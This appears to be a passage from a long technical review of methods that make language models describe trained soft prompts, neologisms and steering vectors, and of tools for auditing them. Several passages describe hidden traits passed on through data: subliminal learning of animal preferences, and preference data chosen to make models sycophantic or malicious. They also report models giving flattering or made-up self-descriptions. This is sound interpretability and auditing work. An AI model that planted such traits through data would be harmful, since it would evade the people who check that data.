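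The word for frequent use of "like" had a similar effect. Gemma's answers to the questionnaire are full of "like", but they describe a focus on single, isolated thoughts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini responded to Gemma's writing style rather than its description of itself. Gemini's instruction asks for fillers such as "like", but also for a solitary and introspective tone. With that instruction, "like" made up 3.1% of the words in Gemma's answers, compared with 9.3% with the vector.

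Hewitt and colleagues present the long descriptions as a measure of all the useful information in the twelve answers. That is a fair description of the 83%, but the figure does not measure self-knowledge, because anyone can observe a vector's effect by running the model on ordinary questions. A useful comparison would be to give Gemini twelve ordinary answers written under the vector's influence and have it write an instruction from those. If that instruction scored as well, the questions about meaning would have added nothing.

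### Synonyms for the starting word

The synonyms come from Gemma alone and are much weaker, possibly in part because some of them describe the word the vector started from. The vector for frequent "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The vector for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". In one reply about the single-sentence word, which also began as "accurate", Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although the question didn't contain the word "accurate".

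Lester and colleagues similarly observed that trained vectors often stay close to the label they started from. Asking for an "exact" answer closes 36% of the gap for short answers, but asking for an "accurate" one already closes 27%. Most of the synonym's effect could therefore come from the starting word rather than from training.

Training can move a vector well away from its starting point, however. The vector for long answers also began as "accurate", yet its synonyms were "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", which fit long answers. These synonyms barely work as instructions, and asking for a "detailed" answer did not lengthen the answers at all. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, both starting from "general". For the word that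 produces short answers, the model gave synonyms including "brief" and "succinct". For the one that produces answers suited to schoolchildren, it gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". None of these is a synonym of "general", and they read like descriptions of the trained behaviour, though Park and colleagues did not put them through a plug-in test.

Asking for synonyms both before and after training would separate the two sources. Any synonym that appears both times probably comes from the starting word.

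### "Give me a lack answer"

Some descriptions pass the plug-in test but give a human reader little information. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed words to match, including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

In a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the team first thought "lack" was a failure because they had expected something like "short" or "concise". But adding "Give me a lack answer" to the questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." According to Hewitt, asking Gemma directly for a single sentence doesn't produce this clipped tone, so in that respect "lack"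 describes the vector better than the wording the team had expected.

The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, cutting the median length of its answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that look unrelated to people but produce the same behaviour in models. Another example is "unrivaled", which closes 25% of the gap for flattery.

It isn't clear how strange "lack" is. A model might take "a lack answer" to mean an answer that lacks something, and so shorten it. It might also misread the word. Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a second-hand summary of the version published in 2026, reports that "lack" cuts GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, and that GPT-5 sometimes mentions "laconic". Other nouns can shorten answers too. Asking Gemma for a "text" answer reduced the average to 17.7 sentences,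 while asking for a "record" answer changed almost nothing. Finding out how much of the effect comes from the meaning Gemma gave the new word would require trying a few dozen unrelated nouns in the same sentence.

Whatever the explanation, "lack" has only one of the two qualities that Patel and colleagues want from a readable prompt. It is fairly faithful, because it captures much of what the vector does, but it would mislead a person who read it without running the test.

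### When the behaviour takes over the description

The compliments and stray "like"s in Gemma's answers are a mild form of a problem that can be worse for ordinary soft prompts. A soft prompt is trained to change the model's response to whatever message follows, including a request for a description, so the trained behaviour shows up in the description too.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a researcher's web post from April 2026, trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B respond in Spanish, put them in front of the user's message, and asked the model to explain the instruction at the start of the message. Every description was in Spanish. One began by promising to put the instruction "en español sencillo" (in simple Spanish), though nobody had asked for Spanish.

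An observer can easily guess from this what the soft prompt does, but only from the model's behaviour. Other behaviours would be harder to recognise in a description. A soft prompt that makes the model refuse requests could also make it refuse to describe the prompt, and one that makes it give wrong answers could make the description wrong.

The model did little better at describing the post's prompt for concise answers, which works almost as well as the written instruction. The model's descriptions included "Rewrite." and a claim that the instruction meant "Continue the text". Only the top candidate mentioned concision, but as part of a request for a concise summary of the instruction itself.

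### Training the vectors inside a sentence

The author's remedy was to give the vectors a grammatical role during training. The four vectors filled the gap in a short command instead of standing alone in front of the message. Each training step used one of several frames, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___." and "You should ___.", or the gap with no other words. The frame already expresses a command, so the vectors only have to supply its content. Varying the frame makes the vectors less likely to depend on any particular wording.

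| Target behaviour | KL divergence closed, usual position | KL divergence closed, in frames | Sample description, usual position | Sample description, in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 97% | 99% | "Rewrite." | "Be concise." |
| Answers in Spanish | not reported | not reported | (in Spanish) | "Please respond in Spanish." |
| Steering vector | 76% | 66% | "Re-write." | "Emulate J.G. Ballard." |

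With frames, all the published descriptions of the prompt for concise answers were correct, and one matched the original instruction word for word. The descriptions of the Spanish prompt were now in English. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), an earlier summary by the same author, mentions similar success with a prompt for wrong answers but gives no figures.

The author suggests that frames may also explain why Gemma could describe neologisms. Hewitt and colleagues trained their neologisms inside "Give me a ___ answer", so the vectors had a grammatical role from the start. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they never trained a neologism without a sentence around it. Neologisms also differ from the four-vector prompts in other ways. Each is a single vector, starts from a real word and is trained with a different loss. Hewitt writes that nobody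 has yet worked out the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned.

The test with "Be concise." was also easy. The soft prompt had to imitate a model that was following that exact instruction, and "Be ___." was among the training frames. Four vectors that together acted like the word "concise" would have solved the task, and such vectors should be easy to describe.

### Comparing features inside the model

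The author also looked for the difference in the model's hidden states, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few parts from a large fixed collection:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b.

Each d is a direction, called a feature, that the autoencoder learned from ordinary text. Each z measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. Nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. The difference between x and the sum is the reconstruction error. A large error suggests that the hidden state is unlike those that ordinary text produces.

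At layer 17, halfway through the network, the error for the usual soft prompt for concise answers was about 50 times the error for random tokens. Training in frames brought it close to that baseline. Of the 532 features active at layer 17 for the written instruction "Be concise.", the usual soft prompt shared 5, mostly ones that respond to anomalies and noise. The framed prompt shared 36, including features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". For Spanish, the written instruction activated 210 features, of which the usual prompt shared 10 and the framed prompt shared 27.

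The labels of the shared features are more persuasive than their number. Even the framed prompt for concise answers shares less than 7% of the written instruction's features, and part of that overlap may come from the frame. Hidden states depend on earlier words, so putting "Be" before both "concise" and the soft vectors could activate some of the same features whatever the vectors contain. One feature that appeared for every framed prompt responds to command verbs, as expected when the frame is a command. A feature for brevity is harder to explain this way. Putting random vectors in the same frames would show how much overlap the frames alone create.

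The author's explanation is that a model can describe hidden states only if they resemble those of ordinary text. The Spanish prompt fits this explanation less well. Its reconstruction errors were much closer to normal even without frames, yet the model still couldn't describe it in English. That failure seems to come more from the prompted behaviour affecting the answer than from unfamiliar hidden states.

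### A behaviour with no written instruction

Short instructions for concise answers and Spanish existed before the soft prompts did, but the last target had no such instruction. For it, the author used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's hidden states as it runs to shift its behaviour. This one pushed Gemma away from its usual role as a helpful assistant and towards theatrical characters. Asked to describe a perfect morning, the steered model wrote of damp "clinging to the window, a whisper of salt and something older".

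A soft prompt trained in frames to imitate this behaviour produced the description "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator", which fits the sample well. It also produced "Emulate J.G. Ballard" (an English novelist) and two commands naming things that don't seem to exist, "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer".

The author thinks the model invented names because no real name fit the slot, and points to active features for proper nouns and rare fragments of names. The frames may have encouraged this, because a model continuing "Be ___" or "Act ___" will tend to supply a character or a quality. The steering vector activated many features for tone, on words like "hypnotic" and "decadent", but the author found none of its top tone features in either soft prompt. The framed prompt also activated a feature for literary self-reference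 that the steering vector did not. The descriptions may therefore be true of the soft prompt, which closed only 66% of the KL divergence, but not of the behaviour it was meant to copy.

Park and colleagues also saw invented words. When asked about the neologism for child-friendly answers, their Mistral model produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and defined the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that these words were failed attempts to write the neologism, which the model had seen only in questions. Hewitt and colleagues prevented this by blocking the new word from the output. An invented word can therefore result from trouble producing a word, and doesn't necessarily stand for a concept that English lacks.

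The post doesn't report a plug-in test, which would have been simple to run. The test would involve giving Gemma the instruction "Emulate J.G. Ballard", measuring how much of the KL divergence this removes, and doing the same for the Bijagalese windjammer. Researchers who generate many candidate descriptions and score them against data do something similar. Without such scores, the evidence is a handful of sample descriptions for three targets, all from one 4-billion-parameter model.

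### Does readability cost performance?

Patel and colleagues found that making prompts more readable made them less effective. They used RLPrompt, an existing method that trains a small network to write prompts out of real words and rewards it when a prompt improves the host model's accuracy. To encourage readable prompts, they added a reward for low perplexity, measured by a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so it is low for text the model predicts well.

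The host model was DistilGPT2, which is tiny by current standards, and the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative. With five-word prompts and no reward for readability, accuracy was 81%. Adding a small reward for low perplexity reduced it to 71%, and rewarding only low perplexity left it at 50%, no better than guessing. Despite the loss in accuracy, the prompts were hardly any easier to read. A sample prompt trained for accuracy alone reads "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", and one trained with the small reward reads "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". A fifteen-word sample trained with the same small reward just repeats "Site", "Manager" and "State". On a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, individual words became easier to understand while the content score fell by about 10%, but the prompts still didn't form sensible phrases.

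Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, but their results support a narrower claim. Perplexity was a poor measure of readability, as they acknowledge, because a string of repeated words can have low perplexity and mean nothing. They also required the prompt itself to consist of readable words. With frames, the vectors can take any value, and only the model's description of them has to be readable.

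The framed prompt seems to avoid the trade-off for concise answers, where it closed slightly more of the KL divergence than the usual prompt. For the steering vector, it closed 10 percentage points less. The steering vector is the more relevant case because people have the most reason to use a soft prompt when no short instruction will do. Some of the vector's effect may not fit into the blank in "Be ___", in which case the framed prompt would not learn that part and a description of the prompt would omit it. But the post gives only one figure for each condition, and two training runs can differ by chance. Repeating the training from several random starting points, on more targets that lack a written instruction, would show whether the framed prompt consistently does worse on such targets.

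## Generating many descriptions and scoring them against data

A model asked to describe a soft prompt may answer well on one attempt and uselessly on the next. Hu and colleagues found that when the model didn't give a stock answer, it sometimes misunderstood the unusual request and repeated the user's message. Hewitt and colleagues pooled the answers to their questionnaire because some questions produced no useful answers for some neologisms.

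Pooling answers does not identify which ones to trust, so Hu and colleagues score each description. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent VErbalization), has the model write hundreds of candidate descriptions and keeps those that best fit the data used to train the soft prompt.

### How SALVE works

The first stage is ordinary prompt tuning with 128 vectors, initialized randomly with the same spread as the model's embeddings. In the main experiments, gradient descent runs for 2,500 steps on 10,000 question-response pairs. The vectors replace the system prompt, so that a later request to repeat the system prompt refers to them.

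The second stage turns the vectors into text:

1. With the vectors in place, ask the model to repeat its system prompt. Hu and colleagues alternate between four requests, such as "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." They also write the start of the reply, for example an opening quotation mark.
2. Sample 64 possible first sentences.
3. Take the vectors out, put each candidate in as the system prompt, and measure the model's next-token loss on 256 training examples.
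4. Keep the four candidates with the lowest loss. Put the vectors back and sample 16 possible next sentences for each, which gives 64 longer candidates to score.
5. Continue for 12 rounds and return the text with the lowest loss at any stage.

This procedure is called a beam search. It works here because the loss of a description's first few sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole, so the search can drop bad descriptions early. A simpler alternative is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete descriptions and the one with the lowest loss is kept.

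The vectors influence what the model writes, but they play no part in the scoring.

### Subliminal learning as a test

Testing such a method requires data with a known source that nobody can guess by reading the data. Subliminal learning provides this. A teacher model, such as the one Hu and colleagues told to love an animal, continues number sequences, and a filter removes anything that isn't a number from its responses. A student model, usually a copy of the teacher without the prompt, trains on the numbers and then names that animal as its favourite more often than before.

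The effect on students depends heavily on how they are trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. With the size of addition that worked best, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Training all the weights instead produced no effect.

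Hu and colleagues found that SALVE, which doesn't need a student, could name the animal even from numbers that left Llama students almost unchanged. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during the students' training, or trained only the embedding table, the same numbers did shift the students' preferences. The trait was evidently in the data, but students trained the usual way hadn't learned it.

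### Why the numbers point to one prompt

Hu and colleagues give an argument that, in theory, such a dataset identifies the prompt behind it. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any other prompt. By the identity that splits an expected loss into two parts, the same model's expected loss under s is

L(s) = H(s*) + D(s*‖s),

where H is the entropy of the teacher's responses and D the KL divergence. Only D depends on s, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so no prompt can have a lower loss than s*.

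Another prompt could still tie with s* if it gave exactly the same probabilities. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues extend a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) to output probabilities. The original theorem states that two different texts almost surely lead to different final hidden states. "Almost surely" means that the chance of a collision is zero if the model's starting weights are random, and that it stays zero after a finite number of training steps.

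The argument assumes unlimited data, exact arithmetic, a teacher that samples from its full probability distribution, and the ability to search all possible texts. In practice, the datasets have 10,000 filtered responses, Qwen's default settings cut off unlikely tokens and penalise repetition, and nobody can search every text.

Even under these assumptions, the result covers only texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only when the inputs are restricted. An arbitrary input that reproduces a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all. A soft prompt is such an arbitrary input, so many different soft prompts might fit the same outputs equally well.

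Even if one prompt is uniquely best, the next-best prompts may not have a similar meaning. SALVE relies on that similarity in practice, because it never finds the exact original prompt.

### Recovering the animal

In their main test, Hu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four animals (cat, dog, eagle and owl), with five runs per animal. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One description begins "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". The model chose the target animal 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 4% with no prompt.

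Best-of-N sampling also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so in this test the gain came from scoring many descriptions rather than building them sentence by sentence. LARGO, an earlier method that alternates between training a soft prompt and asking for a single description, succeeded in 7 of 20 runs.

Seven other methods searched for a prompt without asking the model to describe a soft prompt, and none named the animal in any of their 20 runs. One of them, OPRO, had GPT-5.4-mini propose 400 prompts per run from example data and the scores of earlier attempts. The resulting prompts were sensible instructions about numbers, such as telling the model to be a strict solver of numeric puzzles. The other six methods used gradients to choose tokens, and some of their prompts fit the data well but were gibberish.

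These methods can work when the instruction is visible in the data. In a separate experiment, the teacher's prompt allowed only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, and OPRO, SALVE and LARGO each recovered the rule in all five runs. The methods therefore seem to have failed with animals because the trait was hidden, rather than because the setup was faulty.

The gibberish prompts also show that a low loss on number sequences is weak evidence about what a prompt does elsewhere. Prompts from GBDA, a gradient-based method, had an average loss of 0.452, almost the same as LARGO's 0.449. But they led the model to choose the target animal only 9% of the time, compared with 38% for LARGO's. SALVE's descriptions are more useful partly because the model wrote them as ordinary sentences.

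### Teachers without a written prompt

The identifiability argument no longer applies if the teacher's preference didn't come from a prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this case with steering vectors. They trained the vectors on 50 examples of a model naming its favourite animal and added them to the teacher's hidden states at nearly every layer. They used nine animals and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four runs for each combination.

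SALVE named the animal in 22 of 108 runs (14 with Qwen, 5 with Llama and 3 with OLMo). In another 36, the search considered a candidate that named the animal but chose a different text because it had a lower loss. In the remaining 50, no candidate named the animal.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a generic prompt sometimes fits steered data better than one about the animal. A short text can't reproduce everything a steering vector does, so the search selects the prompt that reduces the loss most, which may be one about the format of the numbers.

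Even 22 may overstate the number of successes, because the test only checks for the animal's name. One successful description for eagles repeats "Eagle", "Owl", "Falcon" and "Hawk" over and over, and would also have counted as a success for owls. A description for dogs asks whether owners should have all dogs spayed or neutered. Another asks for a sentence containing the words "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play". None of these three states a preference for an animal. Common animals can also appear by chance. In a later experiment that had nothing to do with animals, one of Qwen's descriptions said that 90% of its inside jokes would be about cats.

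### An auditor reads the descriptions

The third test used real preference data, in which each question comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 such pairs and a prompt telling a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to flatter the user and agree with everything. They kept the 25,000 pairs for which this prompt most increased the model's preference for the chosen answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to flattery, but models trained on them become more sycophantic. A second dataset, selected with a prompt for an evil AI, makes models more malicious.

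Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each dataset with each of five models. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as an auditor because searching for a keyword wouldn't work here. The auditor read a recovered prompt and predicted five ways training on the data might change a model. In a second call, Claude judged whether any of the five predictions matched the true trait. A description's score is the share of ten repetitions in which a prediction matched.

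| Test | Measure | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted teacher | Runs naming the animal | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Steered teacher | Runs naming the animal | 9 of 108 | 22 of 108 |
| Flattery data | Average auditor score | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Malicious data | Average auditor score | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Beam search helped in the harder tests. For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on randomly chosen preference pairs. Nearly all of those descriptions were generic and scored zero. The one exception was an empty description, which scored 0.4 for flattery. With nothing to read, Claude probably guessed flattery because it is a common fault in language models. With five guesses and a judge instructed to grade charitably, Claude can succeed a few times without any information from the description.

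Poor descriptions can also score high. For the malicious data, Llama produced a string of broken phrases, including "You evil Hack", that scored 1.0. A description by OLMo for the flattery data also scored 1.0. It contains a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs", although nothing in the selection prompt concerns food. The auditor score measures whether a description contains a usable clue, which is what someone screening a dataset needs, but not how much of the rest is invented.

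Some of the additions clearly come from the model that wrote the description. Qwen's descriptions drifted into Chinese. On the random pairs, OLMo's descriptions twice stated that its system prompt called it DeepSeek R1, another company's model. In another experiment, with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the data consisted of harmful requests and answers in a cipher the model had learned. Many descriptions mentioned harmful topics only as things the assistant must refuse. Hu and colleagues suspect that Gemma's safety training affected its wording. A reader who took these descriptions literally would wrongly conclude that the data train the model to be cautious.

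### A report on the vectors or a summary of the data?

SALVE scores each candidate against the data, with the vectors removed. If the search could try every possible text, it would return the one with the lowest loss, and the vectors would have no influence on the result. The identifiability argument is about this ideal search and doesn't involve a soft prompt. It explains why a well-chosen text describes the source of the data, but it doesn't show whether the model can describe its vectors.

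A real run scores at most 768 candidates, so the model's choice of proposals matters a great deal. LARGO's results suggest that the vectors steer those proposals. It generates only 25 descriptions per run, yet it named the animal in 7 of 20 runs. Its best attempt on the owl data expresses a passion for "Bumblebee like birds", which is wrong but close. A model with no soft prompt would be unlikely to mention birds when asked for its system prompt.

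OPRO's failure supports the same conclusion, since it had the scores but no soft prompt. However, it also used a different model and had the numbers available while writing, which may have steered it toward number puzzles. A cleaner comparison would use the same Qwen model, the same four requests and the same search, but no trained vectors. Hu and colleagues report no such run, even in their appendices. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* repeats its whole procedure without the vectors as a control for its own descriptions of soft prompts.

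The control matters because the search can build on a single lucky sentence. Suppose a model without trained vectors mentioned owls in one of every thousand sentences. If the candidates were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of 768 mentioned owls, and the scoring might then select it. The true rate could be far lower, but nobody can tell from the published results.

Hu and colleagues have two controls with neutral data. One uses the random preference pairs, and the other replaces part of the subliminal data with unrelated numbers. As the share of unrelated numbers grew, SALVE's descriptions mentioned the animal less often. Both controls change the soft prompt's training data and the scoring data together, so they can't separate the two contributions. One could separate them by training the soft prompt on neutral numbers and scoring the descriptions on numbers from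 the cat-loving teacher. If the descriptions still mentioned cats, the scoring would be responsible.

The vectors and the scoring may disagree for the steered teachers. In the 36 runs where the search rejected a candidate with the right animal, the vectors may have encoded the preference while the summary of the data omitted it. But some of these candidates will have named the animal by chance, so the number of real disagreements is unknown.

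### Why asking once does so much worse

Ordinary soft prompts did poorly when Kongsomjit and colleagues patched them with fixed layers, and when Gemma was asked to describe them directly. SALVE's soft prompts are also ordinary, in that they start from random values and are trained without a surrounding sentence.

Part of the explanation is probably that the model can produce good descriptions but rarely does, so asking once tends to miss them. If so, a bad answer is weak evidence that the vectors lack the information. But the experiments differ in other ways. SALVE's vectors are placed where instructions normally go, which may help in the same way as training inside a sentence. SALVE also uses 128 vectors, and Ramati and colleagues got better descriptions from longer soft prompts. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

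SALVE chooses a description using only the training data, so it also works on a dataset whose hidden trait is unknown. The search over layer pairs for patching, by contrast, requires knowing the correct answer.

Someone who receives a soft prompt without its training data can't apply this score directly. They could instead run the model with the soft prompt, collect its responses to many questions, and use those as the data. The ranking would then depend only on how well each text reproduces the vectors' effect on the model, for the same reason as in the identifiability argument. There may be no text that reproduces that effect fully, because the vectors weren't derived from a text.

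## Training a model to read the vectors

Hu and colleagues leave the host model as it is and search through hundreds of its descriptions for a good one. Another option is to train a model until most of its descriptions are good. The host model's own training never paired these vectors with descriptions, and it didn't include hidden states placed at the input either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that a copy of a model not trained for this task describes hidden states with nonsense. They think this is because the model had never been given a hidden state in place of an embedding.

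Training normally requires examples with correct answers, but nobody knows the correct description of a soft prompt. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of known descriptions.

### A translator for soft prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues assume that a true description of a task is also a true, if incomplete, description of a soft prompt trained on it. So they collected thousands of tasks with known descriptions, trained a soft prompt on each, and trained a "translator" to produce each task's description from its soft prompt's vectors. They built two such collections and trained a separate translator on each.

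The classification translator was trained on the 5,500 synthetic datasets used in the patching retest. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model generated five related labels for each dataset and 100 sentences for each label. The target description for each dataset was its list of labels.

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the general translator on Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks with written instructions. They dropped very long examples and tasks with fewer than 500 examples, which left 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing. Each task's instruction served as its description. Since 539 pairs are few, they added ten paraphrases of each instruction.

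Every soft prompt has 20 vectors and belongs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each translator starts as a copy of that model, takes the 20 vectors as input, and learns to continue with the description by minimising the next-token loss. Only a small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes during training. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns a correction

W′ = W + s · BA,

where s is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. Kongsomjit and colleagues use rank 4, which means that B has four columns and A has four rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, the correction has 32,768 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The whole process, including training the soft prompts, took about three days on the hardware they used for patching.

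### What the translators got right and wrong

On held-out synthetic datasets, the classification translator had a recall of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.68, while patching scored zero on both. The translator produced "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo" for the musical-instrument prompt that patching had turned into a question about Shakespeare and Marlowe. The list includes all five correct labels and three wrong ones. The translator also named four of the five kinds in a prompt that sorts medicines.

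A translator that ignored the vectors could not score this well, because the labels change from one dataset to the next. But the trained translator may have benefited from similarities between its training and test sets. The same Mistral model invented all the label sets, and Kongsomjit and colleagues don't report how many test sets closely resemble a training set. If many do, the translator could succeed by matching a soft prompt to a familiar group of labels, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar task.

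The five tasks from the original patching experiments are a better test of this, since neither collection was built from them.

| Task | Labels found by classification translator | Its F1 score | Wrong words it added | Task according to general translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | none | Film reviews: positive or negative |
| Subj | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | "neutral" | Amazon food reviews: subjective or objective |
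| AG News | 4 of 4 | 0.57 | "contracts", "estate" and others | News: the four topics, plus entertainment and health |
| TREC | 5 of 6 | 0.62 | "title", "date" and others | Questions: entity, location or description |
| SST-5 | 5 of 5 | 0.71 | "wonderful", "awful" and others | Sentences: "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO" |

The translator's results depended heavily on its training data. In an earlier version of the synthetic collection, the five labels in each dataset were unrelated. The translator trained on that version found only two of the five SST-5 labels and two of the six TREC labels.

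The general translator's description of SST-5 is entirely wrong. It defines an "INVITATION" as a request to join a community or group and a "RETWEET" as a call to share a tweet, but the task is to grade film reviews. The classification translator named all five grades, so the information was probably in the vectors. When patching fails, the output is often visibly broken, but this description is as clear and specific as the correct one for SST-2, so a user who did not know the task would have no reason to doubt it.

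Other descriptions mix correct labels with invented details. The general translator's description of the Subj soft prompt mentions Amazon and food, which have nothing to do with that prompt. The translator probably picked up this wording from its training tasks. In another case, the task is to judge whether one event could result from another and to answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator named both answers correctly but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes.

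On the 96 test tasks, the general translator's descriptions had a ROUGE-L of 0.238 with the true instructions, compared with 0.143 for patching. The cosine similarity between descriptions and instructions, using whole-text vectors from a separate model, was 0.427, compared with 0.269 for patching. These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because instructions tend to share phrases such as "classify the sentence". Scoring each description against the instruction for a different task would show how much of the overlap comes from shared phrasing.

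### Using the descriptions as prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues also ran a plug-in test, using the general translator's descriptions as written prompts. The model's answers had an average ROUGE-L of 0.22 against the correct answers, compared with 0.70 with the soft prompts. Their headline figure, that descriptions retain about 32% of the soft prompt's performance, comes from this comparison.

That figure is for the best of ten descriptions for each task, chosen by their scores on the task's training examples. A single description scores 0.18, or about 26% of the soft prompt's performance. The single-description score is the relevant one for someone who has the vectors but no examples of the task. Without the paraphrases in training, a single description scores 0.12.

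Neither percentage is a good measure of the descriptions' quality, because even the true instructions do badly here, scoring 0.236 on the training tasks. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can capture the exact form of the expected answers, which matters for a measure based on shared words, and a short instruction usually can't convey that form. A quarter of the descriptions did at least as well as the true instruction, and 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The 84% includes ties, so the share that helped may be smaller.

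The descriptions also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company, with no loss in performance. This suggests they work through their ordinary meaning, unlike some strings that gradient-based searches produce.

### The task without the method

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translators on descriptions of tasks, so the translators can identify what a soft prompt is for but not how it works. The researchers describe this as the main limit. A translator's description might include sorting reviews by sentiment, but not which words the prompt relies on. The researchers propose building tasks out of known sub-tasks, such as counting the occurrences of a negative word, and training a translator to list the sub-tasks.

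The training labels can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a soft prompt trained for comparing sentences only makes the model check for negations, like the SNLI prompts that Ramati and colleagues studied. The translator's training label would still be the official task, so training would teach the translator to report the intended task and disregard evidence that the prompt does something else.

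The classification results may already show this effect. A soft prompt for telling apart "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow" had an accuracy of 41%, yet the translator listed all five labels correctly. The prompt may still encode the right task, as Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest, but the list would be the right answer in training whether or not it does. The list is a good guess at the task, but it doesn't show that the prompt usually fails at it. Someone checking a soft prompt from an untrusted source needs to know how its behaviour differs from its purpose.

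### Small adapters for a frozen model

The other trained readers were developed for hidden states and related vectors inside a model. There appears to be no published test of any of them on trained soft prompts. They are relevant because they get around the lack of correct descriptions in other ways and could be applied to soft prompts with few changes.

The one that changes least is from Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They keep the whole language model frozen and train only a simple function that prepares a vector h before it enters the input:

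f(h) = αh + b.

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, which gives 4,097 trainable numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The result replaces the embedding of a placeholder in a prompt that asks for an explanation, which is also where a soft prompt vector would go.

The training examples are vectors that already have labels. One set contains about 45,000 sparse autoencoder features with labels generated by a language model. Another contains vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. To make a topic vector, Pepper and colleagues took the hidden state after "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the average over all topics. They trained the adapter to make the model more likely to produce the known label for each vector.

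With a larger adapter that multiplies h by a full matrix, the model's description matched the right topic for 82.9% of held-out topic vectors, compared with 0.04% without an adapter. For a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", the descriptions included "backpropagation in neural networks", although the word "backpropagation" was not in the prompt.

The bias vector b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss on the autoencoder features. Since b is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular vector. It probably lowers the loss partly by making the model write text that looks like a feature label, even if the label is wrong. It may also shift h into a range that the model can interpret, and measuring the loss does not separate the two effects. The topic results show that the model also uses the vectors, because with b alone it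 would give the same kind of answer for every topic.

The larger, full-matrix adapter did worse than the small one on unfamiliar kinds of vector. Pepper and colleagues tested descriptions of autoencoder features by having a model write texts to match each description and checking whether the texts activated the feature. Descriptions from the full-matrix adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded 22.1% of the time, compared with 30.1% with no training and 39.3% for the small adapter trained on the same topics. Soft prompts are a different kind of vector again, so these results favour an adapter with few parameters, or one trained on soft prompts from the start.

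### Training on questions and answers

A label gives one description per vector, but a user may want to ask something specific. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reader, a fine-tuned copy of the model, to answer questions about the model's hidden states. The original model first processes a conversation under an instruction that sets some property, such as talking like a pirate. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model writes the instruction and a question and answer about the resulting behaviour, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". The reader receives the hidden states and the question and learns to give the answer.

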